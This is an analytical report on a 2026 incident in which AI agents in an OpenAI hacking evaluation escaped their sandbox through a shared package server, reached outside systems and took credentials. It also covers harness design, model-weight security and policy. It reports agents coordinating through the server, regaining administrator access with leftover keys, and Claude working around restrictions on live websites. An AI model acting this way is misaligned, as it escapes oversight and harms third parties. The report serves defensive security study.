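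Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, identifies Artifactory as the shared component at OpenAI. It connected the runs to the internet and, because all of them could write to it, to each other. A shared login also made many of them look like a single user. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls correctly blocked a direct connection even though the agent had already taken over its virtual machine, but Artifactory provided a way around those controls.

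### OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test environment's access to Artifactory, then removed the service from the environment completely. It also began requiring every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, which has its own operating system kernel, so a kernel flaw inside it does not immediately expose the machine underneath.

OpenAI has since announced a wider plan for its research systems. High-risk runs will have two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. These runs can't connect to the internet, directly or indirectly, but they may use a service that supplies saved web content when a task needs it. OpenAI will regularly use its own models to test the isolation. It is also adding monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions.

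The new rules for responding to alerts may prove as important as the network changes. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff paged for a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, which is plausible, but it made the estimate knowing what to look for.

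OpenAI's plan addresses the main weakness, an indirect path through a trusted service. Its success will depend on whether the two network layers are separate. On 19 July, agents took credentials that let them change part of OpenAI's cloud network. If the same account can alter both layers, an attacker who steals its credentials could defeat both. OpenAI plans controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries, but it doesn't explain in its report who or what will be able to change them.

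Outsiders have not publicly checked the new barriers. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, and their report focuses on how the agents worked together.

In October, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took the simpler measure of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it called the impact minimal.

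Anthropic's rule is easier to state and check than OpenAI's, which allows research outside the high-risk group to use live web content case by case. However, a test on saved pages can't fully measure how a model behaves on the live web. The rule also solves a different problem, because Anthropic withdrew access it had chosen to give, whereas OpenAI's ExploitGym runs had no direct internet access.

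A ban like Anthropic's would therefore not have stopped the July escape. If it covered training as well as evaluation, it might have prevented one of the events of 26 May. In that event, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload used their permitted web access and credentials they had found online to create repositories on Hugging Face. Developers need to prevent both escapes and the misuse of permitted web access.

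### New capabilities or a failure of isolation

OpenAI presents the incident largely as a sign of what models can now do. In its report, it calls the agents' hacking ability "a critical shift in the security landscape" and advises all companies to prepare for attackers who use similar groups of agents. JFrog largely agrees and adds that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU-hours.

Horatau calls the incident "a major security operational failure". He argues that security engineers have struggled with sandboxes for more than 30 years, and that browser makers learned to assume a sandbox will eventually fail. OpenAI put models trained to find vulnerabilities into an environment that was not built for hostile code. Elastic, a security software company, also calls the intrusion path familiar, though it sells a product that detects such paths.

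Each company's explanation partly serves its own interests. Pointing to a shift in capabilities makes OpenAI's failure look less avoidable, and emphasizing fast repair draws attention away from the number of flaws in JFrog's product. The capabilities are real, though, since the agents found several unknown flaws in a mature commercial product and a new way out almost as soon as OpenAI had closed the old one. A skilled human team might have done the same, but no company would let such a team work unsupervised in its research network for weeks.

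The evidence better supports an isolation failure as the explanation for why the escape was possible. The bug classes were old and the server was shared. Staff saw the activity and let it continue, and the cleanup left usable keys behind. OpenAI concedes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". But relying on nobody finding the next bug in a large server was always a weak defence, and it now offers little protection when the sandbox is full of capable models.

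Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security will not be enough. The article covers the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, whose researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and later as a case of models using unacceptable means to solve hard tasks. Training models not to do this would reduce how often the sandbox has to stop them. But the safety of an evaluation can't depend on the model behaving well, because the evaluation is run partly to find out how the model behaves.

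### Rules for evaluation harnesses

An evaluation harness should treat everything that happens inside the sandbox as hostile, even when the developer's own team trained the model. The trust boundary includes every service the sandbox can contact. A package store, web cache or grading server needs the same scrutiny as the sandbox, because a flaw in any of them may let the model escape.

The safest option is to run tests without a package service. Most tests use a predictable set of packages, which the developer can install beforehand or supply as a read-only copy for each run. This would have put the SSRF flaw out of the agents' reach and left them nowhere to write messages. It also makes results easier to reproduce, since every run gets the same software. However, it takes more preparation, and a few tests of open-ended work will still need packages that nobody predicted.

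If runs must share a service, each run needs its own identity with read-only access. The service should have no general route to the internet. A separate machine that the runs can't contact can download packages, check their signatures, and pass them to the service. A firewall that neither the runs nor the service can reconfigure should enforce these network restrictions.

Signing keys, cloud credentials and test answers should not be on any machine that an evaluation run can reach. The grader should also be on a separate machine and use records that the model can't edit. These measures protect both the company and the test results. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and they can't rely on a score if the model could have obtained the answers or influenced the grading.

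The tasks also need checking. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed with each other. Agents were also more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they were allowed to work. Checking won't remove all impossible tasks, because a developer can't always tell them from hard ones. A harness can provide what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls a "safe exit" by letting a model report that a task is broken and by stopping runs that have made no progress.

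Staff need the authority and the tools to stop a run quickly, and they should stop it by default when an alert is unclear. Security teams see many false alarms from hacking tests, so the harness should record in advance which machines a run may contact. Staff should then pause the run if it sends traffic to any other machine, even if that traffic looks normal for a hacking test. Interrupting an evaluation usually wastes some computing time, which is a small loss compared with an intrusion into another company.

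Before restarting tests after an escape, the developer should rebuild every system that the run could have changed, replace every key it could have read, and find the path it used. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July and blocked the token flaw, but it resumed testing on 7 July with the rebuilt server still between the sandbox and the internet. Later that month, another model used signing keys left over from the earlier activity to gain administrator access again.

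These rules also apply to training. The first attempt on Artifactory came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet, and OpenAI found that some later agents had been rewarded in training for getting around restrictions. A developer that isolates only its hacking tests would still let agents in training reach services like Artifactory, even though training runs use similar tools and far outnumber evaluations.

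## What the evidence implies for protecting model weights

The July incident revealed a lot about OpenAI's package server but almost nothing about where the company keeps its model weights. Frontier developers don't publish the software that stores and serves their best models, so outsiders have to infer how secure it is from public software. That inference depends on three premises: these developers use or adapt the same components as everybody else, they work under the same pressures, and a process serving a model must be able to read its weights. If all three are true, an old kind of bug in a private system could let an intruder copy the weights.

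### From public software to private systems

There is good public evidence that OpenAI uses common software components. It put Artifactory between its tests and the internet, and it runs its community forum on Discourse, which is widely available forum software. Anyscale listed OpenAI among Ray's users. US Representative Casar wrote to OpenAI that its 31 August reply to his questions revealed significant security errors by the company and in the third-party software it relied on. His letter adds no new facts because it assesses OpenAI's own disclosures.

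There is less evidence about other developers. SGLang's page lists xAI as a user, but software projects often name famous users and rarely explain what those users do with the software. The evidence doesn't cover the serving software that holds a frontier model's weights at any developer. A company with a huge computing bill has good reason to write that software itself, because a small gain in speed saves a lot of money. The premise is therefore well supported for the surrounding systems, at least at OpenAI, but mostly untested for the serving software. Training clusters and registries also handle weights, though, so a bug in the surrounding systems may be enough to expose them.

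Evidence about working pressures is mostly indirect. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that "the tech debt of every company masks significant flaws". Tech debt means shortcuts in code that somebody meant to fix later. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, thinks better security would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving staff less access. Mehta (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow model development. A developer racing its rivals has the same reason as SGLang's maintainers to put off large repairs, but it can afford a security team.

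An intruder who controls the program running a model can read its weights. To produce text, a processor multiplies numbers derived from the user's request by the weights, so it needs them in a usable form. Encrypting the weights on disk protects against a stolen drive but not against an intruder in the running program. One of SGLang's flaws from July 2026 let outsiders copy all the weights from a server without an access key. Splitting a large model across several machines helps a little, since each machine then holds only part of it, but unsafe deserialization between those machines can let an intruder move from one to the next.

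Together, the premises imply that someone could steal model weights through an ordinary bug. They don't establish how likely that is, partly because the number of publicly known bugs mostly reflects how hard people have looked for them.

### Objections to the inference

Developers may run private versions with the dangerous parts removed. This is plausible because a company that serves only its own models doesn't need code for loading strangers' files, and an ordinary text-only SGLang server exposed neither of the network flaws that Orca found. Brockman reports that OpenAI's models check code changes and continuously search the company's systems for routes an attacker could take. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings and suggest improvements.

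However, a team with a private version has to merge every public fix into its own code, and a merge on one SGLang branch silently dropped a safety function. Fewer outsiders also examine private code. Hardening makes a developer's system less likely to contain a particular public bug. It is much weaker evidence that the system has no bug of the same class, because developers have made the same mistakes without copying each other's code.

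A private network is a poor reason to leave known bugs unfixed, even though it keeps strangers from sending requests to most of a developer's internal services. OpenAI acknowledges that its own models attacked shared infrastructure from the inside in July. A flaw in Ray exposed even developers' laptops, and a public model server has to accept strangers' requests. A private network still helps, because an intruder has to take more steps and may be noticed at each one.

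The objection that attackers have easier routes is harder to answer. An intruder with a stolen password can log in like an employee, and a dishonest employee may not need to break in. Developers seem to take these risks seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It also quotes the chief executive of the intelligence company Strider as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

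A break-in at OpenAI that same July shows why bugs and credentials are hard to separate. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) describes the intruders as three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India. They were looking for flaws to report, and *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) explains how they got in. A flaw in an image-processing library gave them control of the server behind OpenAI's public forum. A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets people use one account for several services, then gave them access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. One employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was connected to the company's private code.

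The researchers went from the image flaw to an internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They proposed a harmless change there to prove their access and avoided viewing sensitive information. Hacktron, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), dated the entry to 25 July and mentioned "multiple" employees' accounts. OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in four days earlier, so its security staff must have been unusually alert.

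Hacktron used software flaws to obtain employees' access, without having to trick anyone into giving up a password. An attacker who prefers to use credentials may therefore still need a bug to get them. The entry is only partial evidence about weights, because a code repository is separate from the machines that store them, and neither Bradbury nor Hacktron's quoted account mentions weights. OpenAI also responded quickly, fixing its side of the problem about 14 hours after the first report, and paid a $6,500 bounty.

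The relative difficulty of these routes may also be changing. Hacktron found the image flaw with Claude Opus 4.8, which could not build a reliable attack on a standard Discourse server. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers built one overnight. If finding and exploiting bugs keeps getting easier while bribing an engineer does not, software flaws will become more attractive to attackers. The objection is still right about priorities. A developer that doesn't protect its employees' logins should start there, because removing every use of pickle would not keep out someone with a valid password.

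### RAND's attack routes and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, compares 38 routes to model weights in nine categories. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier developers. RAND found real-world examples of the vast majority of these routes. The last column below sorts them by whether they depend on a software mistake.

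| RAND's category | Routes | Role of software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | All four exploit flaws, whether or not a patch exists |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Sometimes, when an intruder gains further privileges |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Two: faulty code, and faulty encryption or login checks |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | None; the problems are wrong settings and less protected copies or logins |
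| AI-specific routes | 5 | Two: flaws in machine learning software, and prompts that cause code to run |
| Difficult access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 3 | Sometimes, as one step |
| Physical access | 7 | Rarely |
| Supply chain | 3 | Sometimes, in outside code that the company builds on |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | None |

By this reading, eight of the 38 routes depend directly on software flaws. This count doesn't measure how often thieves would use them, because unpatched software and a military takeover are each one entry on the list. Two of the AI-specific routes don't require access to the weights, because thieves use the model's answers to build an imitation.

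RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but were very unsure how feasible AI-specific attacks were, including attacks through flaws in machine learning software. Attackers have since exploited such flaws in Ray and MLflow, so these attacks are feasible. It is as unclear now as it was in 2024 whether anyone has stolen a frontier model this way. RAND also warns that public cases understate what states can do, because most state operations never become public.

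RAND rates a developer's security on five levels, by the attackers it could probably stop. Level one covers amateurs, and level two covers professionals who make a moderate or opportunistic effort. Level three covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level four covers most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can carry out more than a hundred a year. Level five covers the operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. Levels two to four each include all the measures from the levels below them. RAND generally put a measure in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks, then adjusted the lists with its experts.

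Software flaws matter more at level three than their share of the attack routes suggests. A developer at this level has to assume that an attacker knows of flaws the developer doesn't, has inside access, or understands the system better than the people who built it. RAND therefore wants any code with access to the weights to be simple and to include as little outside code as possible, all of it well established. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an attacker can send data to.

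A general-purpose serving framework fits this rule badly because it may fill in templates, fetch images and load several file formats on the same machine that holds the weights. A developer could move those jobs to other machines and send the process with the weights only a checked list of numbers that represents the text. A flaw in the template or image code would then no longer give an intruder the weights directly, though the code itself would be no safer.

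### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that the ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that this was well below the level needed to protect against China.

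Secondhand accounts of the ratings differ slightly. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, puts both companies at the third level or a little below it. Mehta's summary puts both below that level, but her article puts them "at or below" it. The difference has some practical importance because a company at level three can probably stop criminal groups and insiders, while a company just below it may have a gap that one of them could use.

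Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. If so, the reviewers presumably relied on outside evidence such as interviews and public documents, and may have missed protections as well as weaknesses. But in its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 as not good enough. It said sophisticated insiders were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, as were state attackers with new chains of unknown flaws. It also said no frontier developer meets that standard, and that it is investing heavily to reach it.

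Anthropic's admission is better evidence than the leaked ratings because the company knows its own systems and had little reason to exaggerate their weakness. The admission may also explain Anthropic's rating of just below three, since RAND's level three includes protection against insiders. This is a guess, and it would not explain OpenAI's rating.

The reviews are secret, so outsiders don't know when the reviewers did the work, which of RAND's measures each company lacked, or which systems the ratings cover. RAND's framework considers five settings, including training, research and public service, and a developer may protect the weights much better in one than in another. Poor data-centre security or the lack of an insider programme can lower a rating without any software flaw, so a security team could learn nothing about pickle even from correct reviews. RAND calls judging whether a real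 system meets its requirements a "challenging and even controversial task", and it does not offer the levels as a compliance standard.

### Removing bug classes and containing intruders

A developer can try to make a class of bug impossible, or assume that an intruder will get in and limit the damage.

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data-only formats | Code hidden in files and messages | Altered weights, and mistakes in the program that reads them |
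| Memory-safe code | Most memory errors | Injection, path traversal and SSRF |
| Machine-checked proofs | Violations of the property proved | Everything outside that property |
| Separate identities | Use of one stolen login everywhere | Theft through an identity that may read the weights |
| Limits on outgoing data | Fast copying of large files | Small secrets, and slow theft that nobody notices |
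| Hardware-protected computing | Reading of the weights by other software on the machine | Flaws in the program that uses the weights |

The first three controls remove bugs, and the others contain intruders. Data-only formats are the easiest control to recommend because they are available now and people can check whether a system uses them.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust stop a program from writing outside its own blocks of memory. They would help most with the mathematical libraries, where memory errors were the largest group of flaws, and much less with serving frameworks and experiment trackers. Python is already memory-safe in ordinary use, yet Python programs still have all four of the classic bug classes.

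Machine-checked proofs are more ambitious. Somebody states a property precisely, a person or a model writes a proof that the code has it, and a separate program checks every step. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Experts had earlier spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Proofs now take much less effort, so developers can consider them for far more of their software.

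A proof covers only the property it states. For one library, for example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads. The choice of property also matters. Pickle runs code by design, so a proof that it follows its specification would only confirm that it is dangerous. A developer would do better to prove that no incoming message can make a model server call any function outside a short approved list. Such a proof is most practical for the small amount of code closest to the weights.

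OpenAI's stated commitments include both approaches. Brockman writes that the company aims to eliminate some classes of vulnerability in newly written code, and that its models' skill at mathematics could help prove software secure. He doesn't name the classes or set a date, and the goal leaves out older code, where many of the known flaws have been found. OpenAI is also designing its systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once, which fits its plan to use separate network layers for high-risk tests.

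Containment protects against bugs nobody has found yet, and often against stolen passwords and dishonest employees too. At level three, RAND recommends that more than one person approve sensitive access to the weights, so an employee, or an intruder using that employee's account, would need a second person's approval. But containment has to be maintained. A team can remove pickle once and check that it stays out, whereas permissions tend to grow as people add exceptions.

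Hardware-protected computing, which RAND calls confidential computing, keeps a program's memory encrypted or inaccessible to the rest of the machine. The owner of the weights can withhold the decryption key until the hardware has identified the program that will use them. RAND includes this at level four, "when available". It would help against a dishonest cloud operator or an intruder who controls the operating system. But the serving program still has to read the weights, and a deserialization flaw in that program would let an attacker run code inside the protected area. The hardware therefore helps most when the program inside it is small and has few bugs, so a developer that buys it still has to remove bugs from that program.

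### A limit on outgoing data

Frontier models take up terabytes, according to RAND, while the text they send to users is tiny. A developer can use this difference by limiting how fast data may leave the network that holds the weights.

As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose that the weights fill one terabyte and that the limit is 10 megabytes a second:

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

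Over an unrestricted one-gigabit-per-second connection, the same copy would take a little over two hours. The extra time gained by limiting the transfer rate helps only if someone is alerted and stops the transfer in time. If staff cut the limited connection within an hour, as OpenAI's new rules for severe alerts would allow, the thief would have at most 36 gigabytes, or 3.6% of the model, which is probably of little use. At the same limited rate, a thief could make almost 20 complete copies in 23 days, the time between OpenAI's first alert and its recognition of the July incident.

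The limit need not slow ordinary text service. A user who receives 40 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at about five bytes each, needs about 200 bytes a second. Even if network packaging makes this ten times larger, 10 megabytes a second is enough for 5,000 people at once. Video takes far more, and so does moving checkpoints between data centres, which makes a research cluster harder to restrict than a text server. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic through all exits, because ten exits with the same limit each would let the terabyte out in under three hours.

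Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. RAND recommends hardware-enforced limits at level four. This seems sensible, because an intruder with stolen cloud credentials, like those OpenAI's agents took in July, might raise a limit set in software.

Some secrets worth stealing are small. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the design of its calculations, is small enough for an engineer to memorize. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency called recent undisclosed discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A written account of such a discovery might take up one megabyte, which would take a tenth of a second to send under the limit. Developers have to protect secrets like these mainly by controlling who can read them.

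### Policy proposals and their costs

Several people called for government action in late 2026. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Rosen wants the government to give the companies specialized expertise and classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND thanked for contributing to its framework, thinks the developers could do a lot more and should be required to.

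These proposals would divide the costs differently. Under a legal requirement like Neuberger's, companies would pay first and could pass some of the cost on to investors and customers. With the kind of help Rosen proposes, taxpayers would pay for the intelligence and expertise, but companies would still bear the cost of isolating their systems and developing models more slowly. Making security a national responsibility, as Feldman and colleagues propose, could equally justify public funding or orders that companies carry out at their own expense.

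The case for requiring security controls is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stolen model would cost its developer $10 billion and everybody else $40 billion, and that a control lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point a year. The control is worth $100 million a year to the developer and $500 million a year to society, including the developer. If it costs $200 million a year, a developer that counts only its own losses won't buy it. Competition makes this worse, because a company may lose ground if it accepts slower development and its rivals don't. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers, though not against foreign competitors.

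Requirements would have to be specific to be useful. An order to reach level three or four would leave a lot to the assessors' judgement, and the dispute over the December reviews shows that a rating does little to resolve disagreement when assessors lack access. A regulator could more easily check whether a developer loads pickled files on machines with weights, or whether it has tested its limit on outgoing data. But companies might then concentrate on the specific requirements and neglect attack routes that those requirements don't cover. RAND makes the same criticism of overly prescriptive frameworks.

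The cost of some protections also depends on when they are added. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes Edouard Harris, a co-author of the report it covers, who warns that dozens of data centres could prove impossible to refit to the necessary standard. If he is right, physical protection has to be planned before construction, and a government that waits will have to pay much more or accept the risk. Software is easier to change later, since a developer can replace a message format in a data centre that is already running.

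Repairing shared software would cost much less than any of this. Brockman asks developers, security companies and maintainers to share confirmed findings and fixes. That would help, but someone still has to receive the reports and publish the patches, and SGLang had nobody doing that. The large companies among its listed users could pay for a few full-time security maintainers without waiting for a law to require it.
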